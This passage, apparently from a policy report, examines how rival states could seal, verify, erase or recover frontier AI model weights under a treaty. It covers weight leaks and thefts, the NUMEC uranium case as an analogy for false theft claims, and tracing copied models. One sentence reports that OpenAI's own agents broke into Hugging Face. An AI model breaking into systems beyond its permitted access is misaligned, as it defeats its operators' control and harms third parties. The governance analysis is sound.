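Both sides have to trust this computer, which is difficult because either of them may have tampered with it. Baker and colleagues write that somebody still has to build small computing clusters that rivals can secure together, and tamper-proof enclosures for servers. But encrypting one file is much simpler than checking AI training. An ordinary server is enough, and the parties could choose one at random from a shop's stock, inspect it and shred it afterwards.

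The computer should hash the file as it encrypts it, so that nobody can swap the file between the check and the encryption. Before the parties shred the computer, they should have it decrypt the ciphertext and check the hash again. If they skip this and the encryption has failed, wiping the originals would destroy the only good copies.

The neutral body can then store the ciphertext at several sites, because extra copies protect against fire and nobody can read them without the key. The shares go to the two capitals before A's staff destroy the drives that held the declared originals.

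### Proving that a file still exists

Inspectors who return a year later need to know that the ciphertext is intact, but reading two terabytes at every site would be slow. A proof of retrievability lets the custodian show that it still has the whole file by sending only a small part of it.

Suppose the ciphertext consists of two million blocks of one megabyte each. Before the inspectors leave, the computer hashes every block and combines the results into a single hash, as in the scheme for North Korea's nuclear sites. Every party writes this hash down. Later the inspectors name 460 blocks at random. The custodian returns each block with the 21 other hashes needed to recalculate the single hash. If 1 percent of the blocks were missing, the chance that none of the 460 was among them would be 0.99<sup>460</sup>, or about 1 percent. The custodian sends less than half a gigabyte instead of two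 terabytes.

This test would almost certainly miss a single lost block. The computer therefore adds redundant data before it seals the file, so that the parties can rebuild the whole file even if 1 percent of the blocks are lost. Any damage too large to repair is then large enough for inspectors to notice.

Even a perfect result does not show that anyone can still decrypt the file, so the parties also need to check the shares every year, as IANA requires. Another trial decryption would be more convincing, but it would put the whole key in one place again and give thieves another opportunity.

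A 2026 proposal would apply proofs of retrievability to retired AI models. Companies such as Anthropic, which has promised to preserve its released models, would regularly post a proof that they still have the file whose hash they registered. The proposal estimates that storing a multi-terabyte model would cost a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over 30 years with backups.

A weakness acknowledged in the proposal is that a company could register a file of zeros and keep it faithfully. To address this, either an outside auditor would confirm that the registered file was the real model, or companies would post their first proof when they release a model. The vault has the same weakness, so the first step includes running the file.

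Such proofs are no substitute for the vault, because the company keeps a readable copy and can use it whenever it likes.

### Destroying the model by destroying the key

If the parties decide that they never want the model back, they can destroy the key instead of finding and shredding every copy of the ciphertext. This method is called cryptographic erasure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated its advice on it in September 2025. According to the notice for *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the new version covers more types of key and clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable.

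The public draft that NIST issued that July notes that cryptographic erasure typically takes a fraction of a second, but sets strict conditions:

- The owner must have encrypted all the data before storing it. If unencrypted data was on the device earlier and nobody wiped it first, or if nobody knows whether this happened, the method is unsuitable.
- The owner must destroy every copy of the key, and must know where on the device it was.
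- If anyone has backed up the key or placed it in escrow, the owner should not rely on the method without a high level of confidence in how and where they kept it.

The final version keeps the main conditions and calls for encryption with a strength of at least 128 bits, according to a summary by BitRaser, which sells erasure software.

The vault is a form of escrow, so the last condition applies to it. Two-of-two has a considerable advantage here, because if B destroys every copy of its own share, nobody can open the vault again, whatever A does with its share. B can be sure of this without inspecting anything in A's territory, provided that nobody copied the whole key during the encryption. Under two-of-three, two parties have to destroy their shares, and each has to trust that the other has done so.

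This makes the sealed copy unusually easy to destroy, but the model as a whole fails NIST's first condition because A's engineers stored the weights unencrypted while training and running it.

### Withdrawal and seizure

Suppose A gives notice that it is leaving the agreement and asks for its model back. The agreement could require B to hand over its share when the notice period ends. But relations would probably be bad by then, and no court could force B to comply. Under two-of-two, A should assume that it will get the model back only if B still wants to cooperate.

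If the model instead stayed locked after withdrawal, B would be better protected, but A would see this as confiscation and might refuse to put its best model in the vault. A two-of-three vault allows a compromise in which the neutral body releases the model on a fixed date or when the notice period ends. Both states would have to trust the neutral body to follow that rule under pressure.

This dispute may matter less after a few years. The main model in the hypothetical laboratory took 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. If algorithms kept improving by a factor of 3 a year, the low end of the range Barnett cites, a new model of the same ability would take 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 times less compute after five years, or about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which is below the MIRI draft's limit. In a long deadlock, A would then lose a model it could easily replace. However, an agreement that also restricted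 research might slow this progress.

The state that hosts the ciphertext could seize it but could not read it without enough shares. It could also destroy the copies on its territory, which is another reason to store copies in several countries. Reopening the vault is more dangerous, because the key and the readable weights are then in one building. If the model is going back to A, the parties can reopen it on A's territory, where A could seize only what it was about to receive.

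An insider has similar opportunities. A dishonest official who copies A's share cannot do much with it alone, and the parties can change the shares regularly. But a technician who copies the weights during the 33 minutes of encryption has the whole model. Two people from each side should therefore watch the computer throughout, and nobody should take electronic equipment in or out. An insider could also have copied the weights on any day before the ceremony, when security was probably much looser.

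### Using the model without releasing it

The parties might want to use the model for an agreed purpose, such as testing its safety or designing vaccines, without returning it to A. They would have to load it onto AI chips that neither state controls alone.

Harack and colleagues propose a data centre of this kind, which both sides would verify and which could run computations without revealing the data. They intend it for checking other AI work, but they also consider putting it in a neutral location. They are more optimistic about pooling resources than transferring them. A state that gives away AI technology cannot be sure how the recipient will use it, whereas the members of a joint institution normally see what the institution does. They judge that agreements to pool resources can already be verified.

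The hardware is less ready. Chip makers already sell processors with "confidential computing", meant to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. Baker and colleagues write that using such features to verify an agreement poses unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, partly because a state may not trust the supplier. Some existing chips might need replacing. A working model would have to stay readable in the chips' memory for as long as anyone used it, whereas the root key is in use for a few hours every three months.

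A slow connection would make it harder to steal the weights. At 10 kilobits per second, sending out two terabytes takes 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> / 10<sup>4</sup> = 1.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 51 years. A compressed version a quarter of the size would take nearly 13 years. But the same connection can carry roughly 300 tokens per second, or 27 million a day, of the model's answers. A user could train a new model on these answers, so the parties would also have to keep a record of them and agree on who may ask questions.

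Joint use would also give each party new power over the others. Baker and colleagues warn about verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If hospitals in B came to depend on a model in the data centre, A could threaten to switch it off. The rule for stopping the model therefore needs as much thought as the rule for opening the vault. It might let either state stop the model immediately if that state suspects theft, but require both to agree to a lasting shutdown.

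### Copies outside the vault

Nobody can use a model while it is sealed in a vault, and Scher and colleagues designed the MIRI draft to preserve access to current, beneficial applications of AI. This is a good reason to leave ordinary models out of the vault. It is a less convincing objection to sealing a model that governments consider too dangerous to run, since the alternative would be to delete it.

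The 2026 proposal for retired models argues that leaving the file with its owner is safer than escrow because nobody has to make another copy. That is true if the owner is trustworthy and the aim is only to preserve the model, but under an agreement between rivals, the owner is the party most likely to misuse the model.

The vault still has advantages over deletion, apart from being easier for A to accept. Both sides can confirm that the sealed file survives and that it opens only under the agreed rule. Inspectors also get a reference copy to compare with any suspicious model they find.

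The vault also removes A's best excuse for keeping another copy. Under a deletion clause, an engineer who found an old backup might keep it in case the agreement collapsed. With a sealed copy in the vault for that case, A has no lawful reason to hold another, and officials who meant to comply would have less reason to hesitate before destroying a stray one.

But, as with a supervised wipe, A could copy the weights a week before the ceremony and still pass every test. In a crisis, A would then have little need for the vault, because it could run the hidden copy while B was still deciding whether to release B's share. B should therefore agree to the vault only if it could tolerate that outcome.

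## Leaked and stolen weights: what earlier theft does to a deletion clause

In the vault example, someone else might have copied State A's model without its knowledge before the ceremony. Even if State A then carried out every step honestly, a readable copy would still exist.

### Models that have already got out

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted a download link for the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked some websites to remove copies, but people were already building new models from the leaked weights. Meta had trained the largest version, which had 65 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per weight per token, that took about 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a little over half the MIRI draft's limit.

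In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model named "Miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from the French company Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

Neither leak appears to have involved a break-in at the developer. The Miqu leak came from a customer's employee, and Meta had sent LLaMA to many researchers. This is why a first declaration needs a list of outside holders. Miqu was a compressed file, so it would not have matched a hash of Mistral's original. In October 2022, by contrast, somebody broke into the systems of NovelAI, a small American company, and stole its image model. Users then blended the weights into many other image generators.

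As of late November 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026. Alper wrote in a Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few cases of stolen weights were known. She was reporting on letters in which Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights.

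Public reports are an incomplete record of breaches because companies can keep them secret. A hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in April 2023, but the public didn't learn of it until July 2024, through a New York Times story that The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). According to The Blaze, executives had decided not to announce the breach because the hacker had not accessed customer or partner information. Unnamed company sources said the hacker accessed only the forum, but a former employee called the breach a "major security incident".

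Companies also have to word their assurances carefully. In autumn 2026 OpenAI found a recording device in a conference room and dismissed the engineer it held responsible. The company said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Like the IAEA's statement that it "found no evidence" in South Africa, this wording describes the result of a search.

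### Distillation, stolen access and lost code

Much of what people call AI theft does not involve weights. In September 2026, three US agencies said that six China-based companies had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). In November, a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The report's two Republican chairmen had a reason to emphasise this, because they were arguing for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems (Yeni Şafak, *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*).

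If a distilled model is over the threshold, the company that trained it has to declare it like any other model. Destroying the American original would not affect the distilled model.

Thieves also steal the keys that customers use to run a model over the internet. The security firm Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that reported incidents between October and early November 2026, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Somebody used one stolen key to make about 800,000 requests in 30 hours at the owner's expense. Fireworks AI, one of the platforms, found no evidence that the intruder had reached models or training data. Stolen access to a model ends when the owner cancels the key, or at the latest when the developer deletes the model.

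Stolen code and plans stay useful longer. Anthropic once accidentally exposed more than 500,000 lines of source code for about three hours, according to Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors say they found dozens of recordings of company conversations on the engineer's computer, many about possible trade secrets. He is charged with intercepting oral communications, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Such material could help a rival build its next model sooner, but unlike stolen weights, it is useless without a large training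 run.

### How well developers protect their weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND defined five levels of security by the strongest attacker that each should stop:

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
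| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The same powers' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's researchers thought level 5 was out of reach at the time and would probably require help from national security agencies. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each side would worry most about theft by the other government, so levels 4 and 5 are the relevant ones.

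Developers have generally promised less. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, activated in May 2025, was meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but it expressly did not cover the most sophisticated state operations. That is closest to RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, but those recommendations do not show what level the company has reached.

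OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was "further controlling access to model weights", after its own agents broke into Hugging Face. Outsiders can't tell from this statement which attackers OpenAI could now stop. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), another Reuters report, cites five people who said staff had complained about lax security since before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it kept its most sensitive work separately and that the main code repository did not contain the weights. According to one source, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work that August. This suggests that management also thought security could be improved.

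Attackers have also improved since 2024. RAND measured their resources in people and money, but AI agents can now do part of the work. OpenAI wrote that its models, without sufficient safeguards, could find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems, and that many outside models would soon be as capable. A criminal group may therefore be able to attempt operations that only a government could have staffed in 2024. A company that has not strengthened its defences since then is probably less secure than it was.

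Scher and Thiergart list protecting weights against theft among the measures that need an early start. For a deletion clause, that protection would have to start before the model exists. Suppose a model faced a 5 percent chance of undetected theft in each of its first three years. The chance that somebody stole it in that time is 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 14 percent, and the owner cannot reduce this by improving security afterwards.

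### Who still has a model after both sides delete

Suppose States A and B have each trained one model above the threshold, and the clause requires them to delete the models they declare. Each state declares the model it trained and destroys all its copies of that model. A state that has stolen the other's model does not declare the stolen copy.

| Before the agreement | A still has | B still has |
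| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody stole | Nothing | Nothing |
| A stole from B | B's model | Nothing |
| B stole from A | Nothing | A's model |
| Both stole | B's model | A's model |

If A stole from B, B may end up worse off than it was before the agreement. Say B's model scores 100 on some test of ability and A's own model scores 80. After the theft, both states can run the model that scores 100. After they honour the clause, A still has a copy of it and B has none. To recover, B would need a new training run, which would take months and violate the limits on compute.

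If A and B both stole weights, neither has a monopoly, but each may think it does. In a crisis, each might take a risk because it wrongly believes the other has nothing comparable.

Even small risks of theft add up when several groups are trying. As an illustration with invented percentages, suppose each state has a 10 percent chance of having secretly stolen the other's model, and the two thefts are independent. The chance that neither state stole is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent, which leaves a 19 percent chance that at least one model survives deletion. If five outside groups, such as criminal gangs or governments that have not joined the agreement, each have a 3 percent chance of having taken a model from either state, the chance that both models are gone falls to 0.81 × 0.97<sup>5</sup>, or about 70 percent.

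Governments also have reasons other than stealing models to spy on each other's laboratories. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival powers can deter one another from a dangerous bid for dominance by detecting such projects through espionage and threatening to sabotage them, and that this could be fairly stable if governments maintain it carefully. But an agency that can watch a laboratory's work from inside may also be able to copy the weights, so a state that relies on espionage to check its rival's compliance also gives its spies opportunities for theft.

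### When the victim does not know

If B knows about a theft, it can report the incident, refuse to delete its own model until A has accounted for the stolen copy, or stay out of the agreement. If B does not know, it will certify in good faith, but incorrectly, that no copy of its model exists.

Inspectors at B's laboratory are unlikely to discover the error, because the surviving copy is in A's territory. An intruder might have left traces in B's logs, but if B's own security team missed them, inspectors who arrive two years later may miss them too. B should therefore certify only that it has destroyed every copy it knows of, which is less than a deletion clause is meant to achieve.

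A thief also has little reason to reveal itself. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and scale to compete with OpenAI on price. A government would probably gain more by using the model privately for research or intelligence work, where the owner could not recognise it.

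Theft could even lead A to accuse an honest B of cheating. If somebody later recognises B's model running in a third country, this would show that a copy had survived, but not who had kept it. B would then have to prove that it had not hidden a copy, much as Iraq had to prove that it had no VX left.

### Possible remedies

Drafters could require each party to delete every over-threshold model it has, whatever its origin. The duty would need to cover intelligence agencies as well as companies, since an agency is more likely to have a rival's model. Miotti's ban on possession, as written, already works this way. A would then violate the agreement by keeping its stolen copy, and an official who knew about the copy would have a legal reason to object.

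A government prepared to steal a model and hide it would probably also break a duty to delete leaked and stolen copies, and the duty would not help inspectors find them. It could also turn a university that downloaded a leaked model years ago into a violator. If drafters exempted all published models to avoid this, a thief could legalise its own copy by publishing the weights, so the exemption should cover only models that were public before a fixed date. The duty is hard to enforce but worth including, because without it a thief could keep the model and truthfully claim to have complied.

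The parties could also disclose suspected thefts when the agreement enters into force. The duty should cover any incident in which somebody might have copied weights, even if the company found no proof. OpenAI's decision to keep the 2023 breach quiet shows why companies should not decide what is serious enough to report.

Disclosure could help the thief, however. B's list would show A whether B had noticed A's break-in and, if so, something about how B detects intruders. B could instead publish a hash of the list and reveal entries only when a dispute arose, but then A would not have to answer for a suspected theft before B deleted its model. A party could also invent a theft to explain a copy it had kept itself.

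An amnesty would let a party surrender stolen copies by a set date without penalty. Inspectors could compare each file's hash with those the other parties had declared, and an unaltered copy would match one. The party it was stolen from might then learn of a theft it had missed, and could look for other thefts by the same route.

If state A stole a model from state B, A could surrender one copy under an amnesty, keep another and earn some undeserved trust. A would also have to admit to spying, since in an agreement between two states B would know who had robbed it. In an agreement with 30 members, a neutral body could accept files anonymously, but then nobody could question the thief about other copies. Announcing the amnesty early might encourage theft, since a government could steal a model and decide later whether to return it. The amnesty is likely to work better for companies and private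 collectors, who may want to avoid prosecution, than for intelligence agencies.

None of these measures would give B back its model. If B had put the model in a jointly locked vault instead of deleting it, B could recover it once evidence of the theft appeared. Companies can already lock away a model on their own. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI said that the model in the Hugging Face incident had been "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from further research access. If OpenAI alone controls the key, it can restore the model whenever it likes, which would suit a victim of theft but give a rival little assurance that the model would stay out of use.

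A joint lock creates the opposite problem. If both states must consent to open the vault, A can keep B's model locked up while using a stolen copy. If B can open the vault just by alleging theft, it can leave the agreement whenever it wants. A neutral body could decide based on the evidence, but B would have none if nobody had noticed the theft. If B did recover its model, two countries would be using it instead of one. That would restore the balance between them, but if the model is too dangerous for anyone to run, it would increase the danger the agreement was meant to remove.

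## The missing uranium at Apollo, Pennsylvania: loss or theft as a cover story

A thief can copy weights without leaving a trace, so a party caught with a model it had promised to delete can blame a theft that never happened. Nuclear investigators have faced similar explanations. In the 1960s, enough highly enriched uranium to make several bombs went missing at a plant in Pennsylvania, and people who have studied the records still disagree about whether it was lost as waste or stolen. In 2004 Pakistan blamed one scientist for selling nuclear technology abroad, and outsiders could not check how much his superiors had known.

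### How much was missing

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) made reactor fuel in the town of Apollo, mostly from uranium that belonged to the US government. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which supplied the uranium, found a large shortage in spring 1965, when NUMEC was about to close a contract for a nuclear rocket programme. In November the AEC sent a team to add up everything the plant had lost since 1957.

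The plant's total loss was 178 kg of uranium-235, according to GAO (1967), a review by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office. The AEC team attributed 84.2 kg to known causes, such as discharges into sewers and chimneys, which left 93.8 kg unaccounted for. The 178 kg was about 1.2 percent of what the plant had received. The team thought this was more than comparable companies lost, but not unexpectedly so.

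NUMEC's records were too poor for the auditors to tell when or where in the plant the uranium had disappeared. AEC inspectors had criticised the company's controls since 1960. The auditors found no evidence of diversion (removal for a forbidden use), but records this poor might not have contained any. Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair* quotes minutes from February 1966 in which AEC staff conceded that their accounting system relied on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" and might miss deliberate theft.

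### Waste pits or Israel

NUMEC's president, the chemist Zalman Shapiro, maintained until his death in 2016 that the plant had lost the uranium in processing and that much of it was in the company's dump. This was plausible because NUMEC described the rocket work as extremely dirty and dusty, and about 700 used filters in storage held uranium that nobody had measured accurately. But when the company dug up old burial pits in 1965, it recovered only about 7 kg. According to TribLive's *Is missing radioactive material still buried in Parks*, Shapiro later said that the government inspectors at the dig had estimated the contamination poorly.

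Later clean-ups found more uranium. Tom Haley, a former NUMEC engineer who worked on the first attempt to clear the dump, estimated that it had uncovered about 30 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to the Valley News Dispatch, a local newspaper. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which ran the clean-up, refused to say how much it had found. At the plant itself, Burnett (1982), a letter from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to the FBI, put the shortage for 1957 to 1978 at 463 kg. Workers had accounted for 95 kg by then, and about 31 kg more was stuck in the walls and floors, which left 337 kg unexplained. These recoveries show that a careless plant can lose a lot of uranium in its own building, but they do not explain most of the shortage.

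Gilinsky and Mattson (2014), both former NRC officials, argue in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* that someone diverted uranium from the plant to Israel's nuclear weapons programme. They point out that NUMEC's owners had close ties to Israel, that the plant regularly sent nuclear shipments there that the AEC did not check, and that four Israelis, including senior intelligence officers, visited Apollo in 1968. In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that one night in 1965 he had seen staff load canisters of the kind used for highly enriched uranium onto a truck, with papers that gave Israel as the destination. He had waited 15 years to say so and had a grievance against the plant's later owner, but he said that a manager had threatened to fire him if he talked.

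The strongest evidence for diversion is a sample that the CIA reportedly took near Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, in 1968. According to Mattson, it contained uranium enriched to 97.7 percent. Only one American plant, at Portsmouth, Ohio, made uranium of that grade, all of it for naval fuel of the kind NUMEC processed. Legal American exports could not explain such a sample, because the uranium sent to Israel for a research reactor was enriched to 93 percent. The CIA has not released the measurement, and Mattson calls the overall evidence "strong but not incontrovertible".

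Shapiro denied any diversion, and prosecutors never charged him. Charles Keller, an AEC official who had overseen the uranium accounts, thought sloppy operations probably explained the missing uranium. But in an FBI interview that Mattson quotes, he added that if he were a thief, he would take advantage of just such careless handling and bookkeeping. The bad records were therefore consistent with both loss and theft.

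### Why nobody settled it

The AEC told Congress in February 1966 that an FBI inquiry was not warranted because there was no evidence of a crime. Mattson found no indication that either agency had looked for such evidence. When FBI agents interviewed Shapiro that June, they asked whether he should have registered as a foreign agent but did not ask about the uranium. The FBI investigated his Israeli contacts in 1968 and 1969 at the CIA's request, but according to Gilinsky and Mattson, it was first told to investigate the disappearance in 1976.

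By 1978 the agencies were also withholding information from one another. In a report that year, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010), the General Accounting Office (GAO) wrote that the CIA and FBI had continually denied it documents and that it could not say whether a diversion had occurred. GAO's *Request for Information Relating to Report on Nuclear Diversion* (1979) called those files vital to a complete investigation but noted that GAO had no power to compel their release. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission inquiry, *Inquiry into the Testimony of the Executive Director for Operations* (1978), describes how officials preparing a public report on missing material chose the words "no evidence". One of them, who had not attended the CIA's briefing, explained that none of those involved had any evidence.

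Some officials had reasons not to pursue the question. Gilinsky and Mattson write that the AEC feared publicity about its weak control over private companies. In 1977 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, wrote to President Carter about the difficulty of keeping attention "away from the CIA's information" during a sensitive period of Middle East diplomacy. In *Sometimes major violations of nuclear security get ignored*, Gilinsky compares this reluctance to that of a person who does not want to report a friend's crime. He concludes that safeguards may fail even when intelligence is good, because governments may choose not to act on it.

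### One scientist or the state

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, confessed on television on 4 February 2004 to passing nuclear technology to other countries. His customers were Iran, Libya and North Korea. He said his government had never authorised the transfers, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan did not let American or IAEA investigators question him directly. In 2008 Khan said that he had confessed under pressure and that the army had known about a shipment to North Korea of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

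Khan had unusual freedom and worked with private dealers in several countries, so he could plausibly have arranged some sales himself. But centrifuges are bulky, and the army was responsible for security at his laboratory, so it is hard to believe that nobody else knew. He had a motive to blame the army in 2008, though, because he was under house arrest and wanted his freedom. He may have acted alone with some customers but not with others. Without access to Khan, outsiders could not test either of his accounts properly.

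Physical evidence did help to test a related claim by Iran. When inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium there, the government said they came from second-hand equipment. Pakistan gave the IAEA centrifuge parts to test, and in 2005 the agency reported that the results tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the traces.

### When a deleted model turns up

Suppose State A has certified that it deleted a model, and inspectors later find the model running. A says that a thief, a rogue employee or a foreign intelligence service kept a copy without its knowledge. State B makes a different claim. It says before the first inventory that someone has already stolen its model, so if a copy appears later, B has an explanation ready. Investigators could look at five kinds of evidence:

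| Evidence | Supports a real theft | Suggests a cover story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access logs | An intruder or employee copied the file | The logs for the relevant days are missing |
| Timing | The party reported the theft before anyone found the copy | It mentioned a theft only after inspectors found the copy |
| Forensic traces | The copy matches the version that existed on the day of the theft | The copy includes training the owner did later |
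| Where the copy runs | A criminal group's or another country's computers | The party's own government cluster |
| Who benefits | An outsider has used or sold the model | The party's own laboratories have used its results |

The version of the model could be the most decisive evidence, like the enrichment level of the Dimona sample. If B says that thieves took its model in March, but the copy contains fine-tuning that B did in June, the March theft cannot explain the copy. For this test to work, B must have given the other parties dated hashes of each version before the dispute. A careful cheat could evade the test by running a version from before the claimed theft.

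Logs are less reliable because the party under suspicion usually keeps them. A could fake evidence of an intruder or delete the record of its own copying. If A had regularly sent hashes of its logs to the other parties, they could detect later changes to old entries, but A could still have logged false entries at the time. An honest victim may also have gaps in its logs, because a skilled intruder deletes entries.

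The location of the copy is most useful as evidence when A blames a single employee. An engineer can take the file home on a drive, but is unlikely to own enough chips to run it. If the model has run for months in a government building, other people must have supplied the chips and electricity. A copy in another country proves less, because A could have sent it there. Motive is even weaker evidence. Israel had a motive to obtain uranium and NUMEC's plant was easy to rob, but neither fact shows that anyone robbed it.

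### How much suspicion a claim deserves

The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose 5 percent of parties cheat, and half of the cheats claim a theft to cover themselves. Among honest parties, 10 percent really suffer a theft and report it. Out of 1,000 such parties, 50 cheat and 25 of those make a false claim. The other 950 are honest, and 95 of them make a true one. The chance that a party claiming theft has cheated is therefore:

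25 / (25 + 95) ≈ 21 percent

This is four times the original 5 percent, but most claims are still true. If better security cuts the rate of genuine theft among honest parties to 1 percent, only 9.5 of the 950 would make a true claim on average, and the chance that a claimant is cheating becomes 25 / (25 + 9.5) ≈ 72 percent. The chance rises because there are fewer real thefts, even though the cheats behave as before. An honest party that suffers a theft is therefore more likely to be disbelieved.

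Investigators can add other evidence to the calculation. Suppose they find no trace of an intruder, which would happen in 90 percent of false claims and 30 percent of true ones. In the first example, that leaves 22.5 false and 28.5 true claims, so the chance of cheating rises from 21 to 44 percent. That would justify a closer investigation, but if a government treated it as proof, more than half of the parties it accused would be innocent.

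Nobody knows the real percentages. With only two or three parties to an agreement, a government would have to guess them, and one that already distrusts its rival would guess higher than 5 percent. Cheats would also adapt, and might deny everything if a theft claim attracted too much suspicion.

### Rules for claims of theft

The strictest rule would accept claims that a model was stolen only when the agreement enters into force. This would prevent a party from certifying deletion and then blaming an earlier theft after inspectors found a copy. But a real victim might not learn of a theft until years later, and the rule would encourage every party to report a vague possible theft at the start in case it needed the excuse later. Drafters could require each claim to give a date and the version taken, with supporting logs under seal. They could still accept later reports as information without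 treating them as a complete defence.

Prompt reporting would preserve more evidence. A treaty might require a party to report within 72 hours of first suspecting that someone copied its weights. At Apollo, more than a decade passed before the FBI was ordered to investigate the disappearance, and by then workers' memories had faded and evidence was harder to find. The deadline would be hard to enforce, because only the victim knows when it first became suspicious. A report made before anyone finds a copy deserves more weight than one made afterwards, though a party planning to cheat could file a false report early.

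A joint investigation would prevent the party with the most to hide from controlling the inquiry. The AEC was investigating a failure of its own supervision, and Pakistan alone decided who could question Khan. Investigators would need the right to copy logs, examine machines and interview named employees. A party that claimed theft but refused this access should not be excused by the claim. Even an honest state might hesitate to show a rival how its defences had failed, so a neutral team may have to examine the most sensitive evidence. Intelligence agencies are still likely to withhold some of their evidence, as the CIA did.

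Liability for insecure storage is the hardest rule to get right. In 1955 the AEC decided that it did not need detailed controls on uranium because companies that had to pay for losses would be careful. *A Safeguards Case Study of the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation* (Altman, Hockert and Quinn, 1980) reports that in October 1964 the AEC also removed security requirements for some unclassified material if the holder was financially responsible for losses. A later inspection found that NUMEC still met the old requirements. The company paid for its missing uranium at about $12,000 per kilogram, so the unexplained 93.8 kg came to roughly $1.1 million. That might worry a small company, but it would be a small sum for a government that wanted a bomb.

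Under strict liability, a party pays for a theft even if it took every reasonable precaution. This gives it a reason to protect its weights, and if the penalty is as large as the one for cheating, it gains nothing by passing off cheating as theft. But it also has a reason to hide a real theft. Suppose the penalty is $100 million and a hidden theft has a 20 percent chance of being discovered. Reporting the theft costs $100 million, while hiding it costs $20 million on average. Reporting becomes cheaper only if the penalty for hiding a theft exceeds $500 million.

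If honest victims kept quiet, the remaining claims would also look more suspicious. If four in five honest victims in the first example didn't report, only 19 of them would, and the chance that a claimant had cheated would rise from 21 percent to 25 / (25 + 19) ≈ 57 percent. Honest parties would then have even more reason not to report.

A treaty could instead reduce the penalty for parties that report a loss or theft promptly and had met an agreed security standard. In the same example, a penalty below $20 million would make reporting cheaper than staying silent. The reduction should apply only if the report arrives before anyone finds the missing copy. Otherwise, a cheat could claim the reduction after being caught. Some cheats would still file false reports before then, but they would have to let investigators examine their logs and interview their staff while the hidden copy was still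 in use.

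## Recognising a retained model from its outputs: Llama 3-V, Pangu and the statistical tests

Someone has to recognise a deleted model before anyone can argue about who kept it. Comparing hashes of the weights fails if even one weight has changed, and it is impossible for outsiders when the model is available only as an online service, because they can't see the weights. People have still traced models to their origins. In 2024 the evidence was strong enough that Llama 3-V's developers apologised. A similar accusation about Huawei's Pangu model in 2025 relied on a weaker method, and the company denied it.

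### Llama 3-V and the bamboo slips

At the end of May 2024, a small team that included two Stanford University students released Llama 3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Other developers soon noticed its resemblance to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reported that the structure and code were highly similar, with some variables renamed. Both models also split text into tokens in the same way and used the same special symbols, which the Chinese team had newly defined.

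The MiniCPM code was public, so these similarities did not prove that anyone had copied the weights. Better evidence was that Llama 3-V, like the Chinese team's model, could read characters written on bamboo slips in China's Warring States period (475–221 BC). The team had trained its model to do this using images that it had scanned and labelled itself and never published.

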